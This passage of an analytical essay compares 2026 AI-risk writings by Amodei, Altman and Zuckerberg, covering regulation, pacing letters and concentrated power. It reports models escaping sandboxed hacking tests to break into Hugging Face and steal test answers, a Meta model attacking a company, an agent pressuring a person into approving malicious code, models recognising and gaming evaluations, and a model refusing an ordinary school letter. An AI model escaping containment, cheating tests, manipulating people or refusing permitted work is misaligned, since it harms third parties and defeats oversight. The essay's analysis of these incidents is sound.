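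Mowshowitz called it "curious" that AI companies came only fourth on Amodei's list of threats. The ranking fits poorly with Amodei's own worry about a runaway lead, since a company would probably be the first to have AI that builds better AI. Governments have armies and courts, but they might not find out until afterwards. Still, neither Altman nor Zuckerberg had listed AI companies as a threat in the essays they had published by then.

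Amodei has also changed his position on democracies, which are second on the list. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of them to gain a lasting military lead. He still wants to arm them and to stop selling chips to China, but he now also wants limits on what they may do at home. He would completely rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. For autonomous weapons, which have helped Ukraine defend itself, he asks for great caution and more than a handful of people with "fingers on the button".

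### Work, wealth and indirect effects

Amodei thinks the history of farming, which reassured Altman and Zuckerberg about jobs, is unlikely to repeat itself with AI. He argues that farm machines couldn't do factory work, so former farmers could take those jobs, but AI increasingly matches people's general mental abilities and would also be good at the new jobs. He adds that AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did, and that developers fix its weaknesses within months. He repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

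Amodei is less sure than Altman that a human touch will protect many jobs. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, felt that Claude had a better bedside manner than the people treating her.

Amodei connects job loss to the concentration of power. He argues that democracy depends partly on ordinary people being necessary to the economy, and that if they no longer were, a few very rich people could control the government. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of American economic output in his day. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Amodei puts Elon Musk's wealth at roughly $700 billion before most of AI's effects have arrived.

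Amodei's remedies are better data on job losses, persuading business customers to do more with the same staff, keeping employees on, philanthropy, and higher taxes on the rich or on AI companies. He describes them all as ways to buy time. He expects AI to be able to do everything eventually, and hopes it will help people redesign the economy.

The shortest of his five parts covers indirect effects. Medicine that makes people more intelligent might also make them unstable. People might become addicted to AI, join a religion that an AI invented, or let AI tell them what to say and do at every moment. The last of these resembles the accidental takeover that Altman described to bankers six months earlier. Amodei offers little here except the hope that trustworthy AI will help people foresee such problems.

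### Good odds, on a condition

Amodei's statement that "our odds are good" rests on the defences he lists for nearly every threat. But in Witte's model, efficacy also requires that people can carry out a remedy, and Amodei is much more confident that his remedies would work than that anyone will adopt them. He writes that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI and that American policymakers have largely rejected even simple measures, but he does not say what the odds are if that continues.

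Amodei also rejects stopping or even substantially slowing AI. He calls this "fundamentally untenable" because other companies would build it nearly as fast and autocracies would continue regardless of what democracies agreed. He thinks only a slight slowdown is possible, if democracies keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China. That would give them a few years' lead, and they could use part of it to build AI more carefully.

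Mowshowitz found this hopelessly inadequate. He believes the current path is likely to kill everyone, and the leader with a reputation for responsibility was proposing only a slight moderation of it. He pointed out that Amodei did not even propose preparing the means to slow down later if necessary. Amodei's claim about autocracies is also a confident prediction about politics, and he distrusts that kind of confidence when others make predictions about AI. He offers no comparable analysis of what a treaty would require or how governments could verify compliance. By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself.

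### Warning and marketing

Kahn called the essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy and a call to action. Anthropic's work on safety has also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which is what large companies want. Kahn noticed how often Amodei mentioned Claude's constitution, which sets Anthropic's models apart from its competitors'. He did not think Amodei was insincere. Quartz was more sarcastic about the essay and called it a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

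Some of the essay is hard to explain as marketing. Amodei asks for higher taxes that could fall on his own company, tells the public to watch AI companies for attempts to seize power, and criticises a government whose goodwill Anthropic needs. But his call for binding rules suits Anthropic, which already pays for classifiers and long safety reports, because a law would make its competitors pay for them too. That doesn't make the law a bad idea, any more than a rule requiring factories to install filters is a bad idea because it benefits owners who already have them.

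Kahn also checked Amodei's record as a forecaster. In early 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90 percent of code within six to nine months. This was largely true at Anthropic, but in most other businesses the share was about 20 to 40 percent. Kahn overstated the January essay's forecast by reporting that it predicts human-level AI within two years. Amodei gave that "a decent chance" and called it very likely only within the next few years.

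In June Amodei wrote that people worry about AI because its risks are real, and that their concern shows democratic accountability working as it should. He rejected the popular industry view that AI has a public relations problem and needs "better marketing".

### June: from disclosure to a government veto

On 10 June 2026 Amodei published "Policy on the AI Exponential" together with a legislative proposal from Anthropic. In January he had wanted companies to disclose their tests and safety procedures. Now he wrote that disclosure was no longer enough, and that governments should treat the most capable models as they treat airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests aircraft and can keep an unsafe one on the ground. His proposal has five main elements:

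- A qualified outside body must test every model above a certain threshold of computing power in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three dangers.
- The government may block or reverse the release of a model that presents unacceptable risks in those areas, and only in those areas.
- The testers may be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
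- Companies must protect their models' weights against theft.
- They must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

The tests cover only part of what Amodei feared in January. He deals with most of the rest through other policies.

| Danger named in January | What he asked governments to do in June |
|---|---|
| AI acting against human wishes | Require tests for loss of control and automated AI research |
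| Misuse for destruction | Require tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Misuse for seizing power | Ban fully autonomous weapons at home, stop police and spies buying bulk data on citizens, keep chips from adversaries |
| Economic disruption | Track job losses, insure wages and reward employers who keep staff; consider a basic income if the losses last |
| Indirect effects | Very little; he leaves the search for purpose to society |

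Amodei changed his mind about disclosure because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously the most capable AI threatened computer security. He expected biological risks to follow soon and thought loss of control might not be far behind. The evidence that persuaded him came from cyberattacks, which he had discussed only briefly in January. The arrival of a danger he had forecast makes his other forecasts more credible, but it is not direct evidence that a model will escape human control.

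Amodei still does not call for the strongest measures. He writes that governments may need to go further if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that they should not get ahead of the evidence. The critic Harlan Stewart had attacked this way of reasoning in January, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Wanting evidence of danger before governments take stronger action also differs from Anthropic's position in 2023. The company wrote then that signs of the worst case might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should assume it could be in that case until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

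Amodei partly answers Stewart in his January essay. He writes that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs, but that forcing costs on companies that don't believe in the risk requires more than that. This distinction between a company's own conduct and the law is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer Stewart, because Anthropic was also continuing to build more powerful models, and other people bear the risk of that whether they believe in it or not.

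The testing plan has two weaknesses that follow from Amodei's own writing. First, he had warned in January that models can recognise a test and behave better during it, so a pass on loss of control would be less reliable than a pass on cybersecurity. Second, the veto he describes applies to a model's release, so a company could keep a model in-house and use it to build the next one. He says this stage brings the fastest change.

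Frazier had warned in January that costly compliance and vague safety standards favour established companies and so add to the concentration of power that Amodei fears. Startups were already saying that the revenue exemptions in state laws did not spare them the burden. The threshold in the June plan would exempt most small companies, but a newcomer training its first very large model would face tests that Anthropic can easily afford. The plan also gives governments a veto, though Amodei ranks them above companies as possible tyrants. He asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but does not explain in the essay how it would work.

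Even so, this was a much stronger demand than OpenAI's proposal eight days earlier for an evaluator that could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the two plans on this point. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington, and predicted new accusations that he was using fear as marketing and rules to lock in Anthropic's lead.

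American legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, although the Democrats' coming control of Congress might change that, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei put forward a further set of principles that month, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that they met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

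## April to July 2026: OpenAI's plan for broad access and Altman's change on pace

In the spring of 2026, Altman wrote about who should hold power over AI. He put concentrated power ahead of every other danger in "Our principles", which OpenAI published on 26 April, and again on 8 June in the plan he wrote with Pachocki, two days before Amodei asked for a government veto. In July, some of OpenAI's models broke into other companies' systems during a test. Within days, Altman told interviewers that the industry might have to control its pace.

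The June plan is titled "Built for broad benefit" on OpenAI's website, but NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* gives the title as "Built to benefit everyone".

### Companies or people

The word counts and shares in this table are rough.

| | "Our principles", April | The plan, June |
|---|---|---|
| Where the first danger appears | Fourth paragraph, after about 100 words of hopes | Sixth paragraph, after about 300 words on electricity and the uses of AI |
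| Share of the text | A quarter of about 1,000 words | A quarter of about 1,100 words |
| Dangers named | Concentrated power, new pathogens, insecure software, unsolved alignment | Concentrated power, AI that escapes human direction, "catastrophic risk" in general |
| Cause | A few companies in control of superintelligence; more capable models | The same, plus competition between companies and between countries |
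| Does the good future depend on solving them? | Yes, mainly on spreading power | Yes, mainly on spreading power, with safety as a standing requirement |
| Who should act | OpenAI, other companies, governments and society | OpenAI, and an international body that could slow development |

In April, Altman presents the future as a choice between one where "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence and one where power is decentralised and held by people. His own company is among the most likely to be in that handful. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) compared the principles with the company's 2018 charter and found less in them about AGI and more about power.

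In both of Altman's futures, as in Zuckerberg's 2025 essay, somebody controls the superintelligence. Altman returns to alignment under his fourth principle, resilience, where he promises to keep doing "great work" on it. But he made alignment the first step of his plan in June 2025, and here he gives it one sentence, as an addition to another safety strategy.

In June, Altman and Pachocki discuss loss of control at greater length. They write that powerful systems must stay aligned with human intent and under human control, and that automating everything would be dangerous and unfulfilling. But they believe "above all" in distributing power broadly.

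Misuse gets less attention in June than in April. In April, Altman gave the example of a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen, and he proposed countermeasures that work against any germ. Amodei had expected little from this kind of defence. The June plan mentions neither pathogens nor cyberattacks. This is a choice of emphasis and not evidence of a change in policy, since five days earlier OpenAI (2026) had listed cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in its public policy agenda. In the same agenda, OpenAI asked for federal evaluations of the most capable models and close monitoring of progress towards recursive self-improvement.

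Altman and Pachocki explain resilience by comparing AI with the car. Cars became broadly beneficial, they write, because societies introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests without stopping people from driving. Most of those protections came decades after the first cars. Learning that slowly was tolerable because each crash killed only a few people, but an engineered disease might kill many more.

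OpenAI had published its proposals for sharing the wealth earlier in April, in a 13-page paper called "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports that the ideas included public wealth funds, shorter working weeks, audits of AI companies and a system for reporting incidents. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment replied that changes this large would not emerge without political effort, and called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the audits and incident reports were good ideas, but pointed out that a political fund whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In June OpenAI endorsed that law in its policy agenda. Leicht's charge is too sweeping, since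 the paper has some usable proposals, but Calvin's example is hard to explain away.

### An automated researcher and the order of the steps

The first goal in OpenAI's June plan is to build an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. Their safety argument is that alignment is a hard research problem, and that people will not make enough progress on it without AI systems that can test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives.

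But the same automated researcher can also make AI more capable. Altman and Pachocki expect AI's work on AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years, so the tool they want for solving alignment would also shorten the time left to solve it. They say the automated researcher must remain steerable and accountable. Alignment research is supposed to provide those properties, and a system that only appeared to have them would be a bad choice to check its successors.

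This may not be fully circular, because a system could be too weak to do much harm and still be useful. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that in 2023 some people wanted to hold off on a pause until AI was good enough to help with alignment, when even six months would allow a lot of research. Its author thinks that time has come. On this view, an automated researcher is worth having if the company is prepared to use it for safety and hold back other work. Altman and Pachocki don't say how they would divide its work.

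In June 2025 safety came before distribution, but Altman and Pachocki no longer put the two in sequence. They list three current goals (the researcher, faster economic growth and a personal AGI for everyone) and make none of them wait for another. They also now treat distribution as one way to achieve safety, because they believe "the safer future" is one where power is widely spread and more of the world can help build defences.

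In April, Altman expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to make sure they have "sufficiently solved" serious problems before going further. This is a weaker condition than the robust guarantee he wanted in 2025, but it is also broader. The earlier condition applied only to distribution, while the new one applies to proceeding with OpenAI's work at all, which could include training a model or using it in-house. The June plan adds a means of enforcing it, an international organisation through which the world could slow frontier development "when needed". Neither text explains who would decide when a slowdown was needed.

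### How near OpenAI had come to Meta

Ten months after Zuckerberg promised a personal superintelligence, Altman and Pachocki promised "everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Both companies now wanted AI to help people pursue goals they had chosen for themselves, and both warned against a future run by a few institutions. Altman and Pachocki's statement that they don't want to automate everything reads like an answer to Zuckerberg's accusation that unnamed rivals do, though they don't mention him.

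They also shared a weakness. By June 2026 Meta was keeping the weights of its best model to itself, as OpenAI did, so "decentralised" in practice meant that many people could use a system that one company owned. A small business with a ChatGPT account can do far more than before, but it can't stop OpenAI from changing the model, raising the price or closing the account. Altman goes further than Zuckerberg by writing in April that democratic processes, and not only AI labs, should settle the key decisions about AI, but he offers no procedure by which those processes could overrule OpenAI.

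In July both companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-source AI, according to Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that neither signed nor backed it. Willison reports that Anthropic responded with its own statement on attacks and authoritarian rivals, which also said the company had never advocated banning open weights.

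OpenAI's texts still differed from Meta's 2025 essay mostly in how much detail they gave about danger. Zuckerberg had not named his safety concerns, whereas Altman wrote in his principles that models might help someone make a pathogen and that OpenAI may have to stop and solve alignment problems. Altman also gave governments a large role in slowing AI and finding new economic models, while Zuckerberg had barely mentioned government.

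### The breach and what Altman made of it

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, had escaped from an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and left off the usual safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and had put them in an isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* lists Modal Labs as a second victim. Hugging Face contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

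This was closest to loss of control among the dangers in these essays. It wasn't misuse in the usual sense, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to attack another company. But the models had not invented a goal of their own either. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that the models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Both points are fair, but they are less comforting for a stronger system, which could do enormous damage while pursuing an assigned task and might be harder to stop.

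In an interview covered in Business Insider's *Sam Altman says the Hugging Face hack is a reminder*, Altman called the Hugging Face breach a reminder of the stakes and warned against an AI monopoly. According to a fuller Chinese report, IT之家's *奥尔特曼谈OpenAI模型入侵Hugging Face* (2026), he said that loss of control is no longer purely theoretical, and that it would be terrifying for one company, person or model to have more power than everyone else combined. He thought security would improve for everyone if more people could build defences.

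Including "one model" in that list connects his two fears, since an AI that took over would hold the most concentrated power possible. The breach supports his remedy only a little. Hugging Face's staff had asked leading closed models to help with the investigation, but the models refused because the request looked like hacking. A Chinese open-weight model helped instead, which is a good argument for giving defenders access. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, this model only analysed the records afterwards and did not identify the culprit, and by then OpenAI's models had already achieved their goal.

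Altman's remarks about pace were newer. On the podcast *Invest Like the Best* he called the breach the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Nolan (2026), in *Has OpenAI already quietly hit pause on some AI development?*, quotes him as saying "We paused training" and that the industry might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden" around each new level of capability. According to Forkast, in 2023 he had dismissed an open letter calling for a pause because it missed "most technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. OpenAI had raised the idea of slowing down several times since then, but in July Altman tied it to the breach and said his company had stopped some work as a result.

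Astral Codex Ten noted that Altman did not say whether the pause covered one model or all of them, and Forkast understood him to mean only the model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and had never meant to release it. Calvin warned that deactivating it might give false assurance, because models learn to cheat on tests from the way developers train them, and the next model could learn the same thing. Some outside experts also thought the breach might have crossed the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety rules, at which the company has promised to halt development until it has better safeguards. If they were right, OpenAI had already committed to a pause. By the end of July, it had not said whether the threshold applied.

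On 29 July, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Altman whether he would discuss "deceleration" with the White House. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman said he wouldn't call it that, but they had talked about the need to pace AI as it grew more capable. According to Сизов (2026), in *Сем Альтман прагне уповільнити темпи розвитку штучного інтелекту*, Altman thought that much of the talk about safety was well founded, but that much of it came from people who wanted, perhaps half-consciously, to concentrate power. SiliconANGLE reports his related worry that people frightened of losing control of AI would trade away a lot of liberty for safety, and took this as a dig at Amodei.

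These positions are hard to reconcile, because whoever paces the whole industry must be able to hold back a company that wants to go faster, which puts a great deal of power in one place. The June plan's international organisation would have the same problem. By the end of July, Altman had not explained how such a body could be strong enough to restrain OpenAI without becoming the monopoly he feared. He did become more definite about why to go slower. In July the reason was to give society time to harden, and by September he expected progress on "alignment and safety" to set OpenAI's pace, as reported in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

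### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that their companies believed AI research could be close to being automated, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said society might need more time, but any company or country that slowed down alone would be at a disadvantage. They asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

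The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signers and said they wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself. The letter doesn't specify the tools, but the journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, expected three kinds of work: designing a treaty that both the United States and China would want to sign, talking to China, and building technology to verify compliance. If two countries agreed not to train models above a certain size until alignment tests reached some standard, each would need a way to detect an oversized training run in the other's data centres, and engineers would have to develop it before a crisis. This is also the preparation that Mowshowitz had criticised Amodei for leaving out in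 January.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter was soft. He read the phrase about addressing "emerging risks" as letting a member of the public think of models that hack companies while a signer thinks of machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it, arguing that fewer people would have signed a plainer letter. He is probably right about that, but the ambiguity means readers can learn little from a signature about how large a danger the signer has in mind.

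The signers' comments support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said survival depended on slowing it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlighted Danny Sawyer of Google, who feared that pacing might do more harm than good but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines shared Altman's worry that slowdown proposals tend to put AI in a few hands but, unlike Altman, concluded that people should start designing a better mechanism early.

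### Who signed, and whose view an essay gives

In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list from the first day, with 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic supplied 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly higher count from that evening, which included nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, about 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's. Signing was voluntary, so the list can't show what the other employees thought, but some very senior people signed, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Altman did not sign, and Astral Codex Ten did not find Zuckerberg, Elon Musk or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the list.

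Altman's missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company and, Altman said, helped with its wording. Pachocki had already supported much the same idea in the June plan. Altman may not have signed because he wanted to avoid pressuring his employees or to protect his relations with the White House. Astral Codex Ten discussed both explanations without reaching a conclusion. Anthropic's position is clearer because its chief executive, several co-founders and the company itself all took the same side.

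Meta did not endorse the letter, and the staff who signed it were speaking for themselves. Zhao wrote beside his signature that the frontier labs were very close to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure, and that this would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". Jason Bohrer, a safety researcher at Meta, named cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Michael Tontchev, who leads Meta's platform for safety tests, compared facing a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against one: "You will just lose." These comments contain more about catastrophic risk than all of "Personal Superintelligence".

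Zuckerberg's 2025 essay is a better guide to what Meta will do than to what people there believe about AI, because Zuckerberg, not his chief scientist, controls most of the shareholder votes. The signatures show that at least one senior person at Meta thought the dangers worth mentioning, so the essay's silence wasn't because nobody there did. On the day Zhao's name appeared on the letter, Zuckerberg made a different argument about danger in the Wall Street Journal.

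## July and August 2026: Zuckerberg names concentrated power as the main danger

On 28 July 2026, the day AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", Zuckerberg (2026) argued in the Wall Street Journal that the danger lay in who would have superintelligence. If only a handful of institutions had it, he wrote in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, they would come to control economics, science and politics, even if they had the best intentions. Meta then disclosed that one of its own models had broken into another company, and on 10 August Zuckerberg made the same argument at about seven times the length in "The Future is for Everyone".

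### The op-ed

Zuckerberg criticizes "many of those who are developing artificial intelligence" without naming Anthropic or OpenAI. He finds their talk "filled with doom" and doesn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He also thinks it is dangerous to believe that only an extreme concentration of power can make AI safe.

Amodei is the most likely target of Zuckerberg's complaint about jobs, since he had predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and was building it anyway. Amodei's reason is that others would build it nearly as fast if he stopped, an argument Zuckerberg does not consider. Zuckerberg's complaint about concentrated power does not fit either rival well. Altman had ranked concentrated power above every other danger in April, and Amodei had listed AI companies among the possible tyrants in January.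 Zuckerberg could reply that Amodei's plan for a government veto would concentrate power regardless of Amodei's intentions, because blocking a release would leave the model with the lab that built it.

Zuckerberg discusses specific risks in 58 of the op-ed's roughly 900 words. For most of these risks, "like cybersecurity", he recommends giving everyone full access to powerful systems. He makes an exception for biology, where he thinks it would help if governments and other institutions coordinated more on releasing capable models. He does not mention that people might lose control of AI.

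The op-ed was also part of a publicity campaign. Five days earlier, Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) had reported on a Meta video advertisement that contrasted the company's optimism with a dystopian vision of the future. Fortune (2026) later described the essay, the op-ed and a round of interviews as a "coordinated media blitz".

### The break-in by Meta's own model

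In early August, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a test, breached a company's systems and made changes inside them. Meta confirmed most of this on 6 August. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), it blamed Irregular, an outside firm that tests its models' hacking skills, for a "misconfiguration" that had left the model connected to the internet. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reported that Irregular told the Associated Press the fault lay in a test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. In the same week, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. One invented online identities to pressure a person into approving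 malicious code.

In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, rules for containing models during tests, and a duty to disclose incidents.

This break-in began with a failure of containment, not with concentrated power. People thought the model was contained, but Irregular had left a connection open, and the model used it to attack a company that nobody had told it to attack. The incident still gives Zuckerberg's remedy a little support, because better defences at that company might have stopped the model, and wide access to defensive AI could help provide them.

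Zuckerberg's essay, published four days after Meta's statement, does not mention the incident. He does cite the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that companies handling security incidents rely on open models to patch their systems, but he leaves out that OpenAI's models carried out the break-in.

### From 26 words to half an essay

In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote two sentences about safety and named no danger. In the essay on Meta's website a year later, he lists cyberattack, biological weapons, government tyranny and the loss of human control, and gives most of them their own section. He still puts the benefits first, writing about 1,500 words on personal agents, tutors, new businesses and what superintelligence will do for science before he lists the risks.

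By a rough count, misuse, tyranny and loss of control take up a little over a quarter of the text. Adding Zuckerberg's general case for a balance of power brings the share to over a third, and adding his section on keeping America ahead brings it to about half. Including jobs and data centres would bring it to nearly two-thirds.

PPC Land counted "balance of power" 23 times in Zuckerberg's essay, or once every 284 words. He uses the phrase to present nearly every danger as a contest between two sides.

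| Danger | The two sides | What Zuckerberg proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Automation and people's growing abilities | Agents that teach new skills and help people start businesses |
| Cyberattack | Attackers and defenders | Wide access, with early help for government |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Attackers and defenders | Control of physical materials, faster approval of medicines |
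| Tyranny | Government and citizens | Personal agents with a fully private mode |
| A foreign lead in AI | Democracies and their rivals | Faster building, chip export controls, no release delays |
| Loss of control | AI and people | Many competing agents, and most computing power reserved for people |

His section on data centres fits the scheme least well, since it is mostly about teachers' pay, electricity and water.

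Treating concentrated power as the main danger changes what counts as a solution. Altman's plan of June 2025 and Amodei's January essay both include work on making the AI itself do what people intend. Zuckerberg rejects what he calls the "conventional view" that developers could perfect or align the technology if they took enough time. Platformer considered this the most worrying part of the essay because it makes safety a question of who has power rather than whether people can control what they are building. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), an interview published with the essay, he said he was "more worried about centralization than I am about any of the specific risks" that others discuss.

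### One superintelligent lawyer, or billions

Zuckerberg supports the theory with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, he thinks justice would be fairer and quicker than it is today. If only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, the same ability would make every system more secure. If only one business had superintelligence, it would beat all its competitors, but a market in which everyone had it would be more dynamic than today's.

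The lawyer example works well because a court is an unusual kind of contest. Both sides use the same skills, a judge enforces the rules, and the loser can usually appeal. If the lawyers are equally good, the merits of the case should matter more.

This only works if people's AIs are equally good. PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg skips the case where everybody has access but some people have far more of it. Meta is planning for that case. It will offer free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing power through what Zuckerberg calls a "dynamic auction mechanism", which he expects to direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures what people are willing and able to pay. A large landlord in a dispute with a tenant could buy an AI lawyer that thinks a thousand times as long. The same problem affects the example of competing businesses,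 since a company with more money can run more copies of the same model.

Cybersecurity supports Zuckerberg's argument better than most critics would allow, because defenders can use the same models as attackers to find and fix their own flaws first. He expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", which seems possible for software. Until then, a hospital with old equipment has to install every fix before it is attacked, because one unpatched flaw is enough to let an attacker in.

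Zuckerberg implicitly concedes that giving everyone a model at once is not enough, because he wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems in advance. He also writes that defenders must "always" have more power and resources than the people they keep in check. His theory therefore depends on an unequal distribution that favours defenders, but he doesn't explain who would decide which users count as defenders, or what would keep the strongest defenders from abusing their advantage.

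Zuckerberg doesn't extend his thought experiment to biology, where the same comparison gives a different answer. One person with a biological superintelligence could perhaps start a plague, but if everyone had one, billions of people could. Even if only one person in a hundred million would ever try, three billion users would include thirty who would. The other users would have the same superintelligence but, as with his 2024 letter, defence might not keep up with attack, because vaccines take time to make and distribute.

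Zuckerberg partly accepts this. He asks for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk because there are few precedents. He observes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have seldom done so on a significant scale, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. This is evidence, but it dates from a time when making such weapons took scarce expertise, which Amodei fears AI will supply. Zuckerberg writes that the strategy should change "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". PPC Land noted that he gives no threshold, monitoring method or procedure for deciding.

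Waiting for examples is tolerable if the early ones are small. With an engineered disease the first example could be the catastrophe.

Zuckerberg's practical suggestions are better than his theory here. He thinks governments will find it easier to control physical materials than the spread of knowledge, which is close to Amodei's reason for wanting DNA suppliers to screen their orders. He also wants regulators to test and approve treatments faster. Both measures would help no matter which company's model an attacker used. But controls on materials restrict what individuals can get, and in the same section he warns that restricting capabilities leads to centralisation.

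### Whose values AI should serve

Zuckerberg argues against conventional alignment on the grounds that "humanity is not a monoculture." People want incompatible things, so a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He concludes that each agent should share its user's goals, within legal and safety boundaries.

He treats two problems with the same name as one. The first is the political question of whose values an AI should follow. The second is technical, because developers cannot yet reliably give a very capable system whatever values they choose. Disagreement among people affects only the political problem. If Meta cannot make one system pursue the goals the company intends, it cannot make a billion agents pursue their users' goals either. The agents could also all fail together, as Amodei had warned in January,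 because they would probably run on the same few models.

The conclusion is also too strong for the political problem. No AI can satisfy everyone about everything, but people who disagree about taxes or religion nearly all agree that they don't want an AI to kill them. A lab could try to align its models with that small area of agreement and leave the rest to users. Laws do roughly this, and Zuckerberg's own legal and safety boundaries would have to do it too. Somebody at Meta would write those boundaries, so the agent would still reflect the company's values.

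Zuckerberg illustrates the approach he dislikes with an unnamed leading model that refused to help draft a school's letter to prospective parents, on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. A lab that trains a model to refuse such requests has gone well beyond safety, and users are right to object. But he does not show that anyone at the lab intended the refusal. If it was an unintended result of training, it is an example of the technical problem he leaves out.

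### Does wide use prove alignment?

Most of Zuckerberg's optimism rests on his next claim, that people will not hand sensitive tasks to agents they don't trust, and won't trust agents that act against their interests. By this reasoning, somebody must solve alignment before billions of people can adopt personal agents, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising them, alignment has been solved.

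The logic is valid, but one of its premises is false, because people use many products that work against them. Around a billion people smoke, most of them knowing it harms them, and billions scroll through feeds that Altman considers misaligned. People may keep using a product that doesn't serve them because it is addictive, because its harm arrives years later, or because all their friends use it.

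Another difficulty is that users often can't judge a personal agent's work. They can tell when it books the wrong flight, but it is much harder to notice that it has steered them towards a slightly worse insurance policy or towards spending more time with it. PPC Land asked whose goals would govern when a consumer's agent deals with an advertising system that Meta runs for its advertisers. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping each person achieve "their goals, not ours", but he never mentions advertising, so he gives no answer. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* reported the suspicion that an agent with access to a person's health, finances and relationships would be a way to harvest data and create dependency.

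Mass adoption gives even less evidence about whether a model might try to take power. Meta's outside testers had already found that the first Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested. A capable system with its own goals would have good reason to serve users well while they were still deciding whether to trust it.

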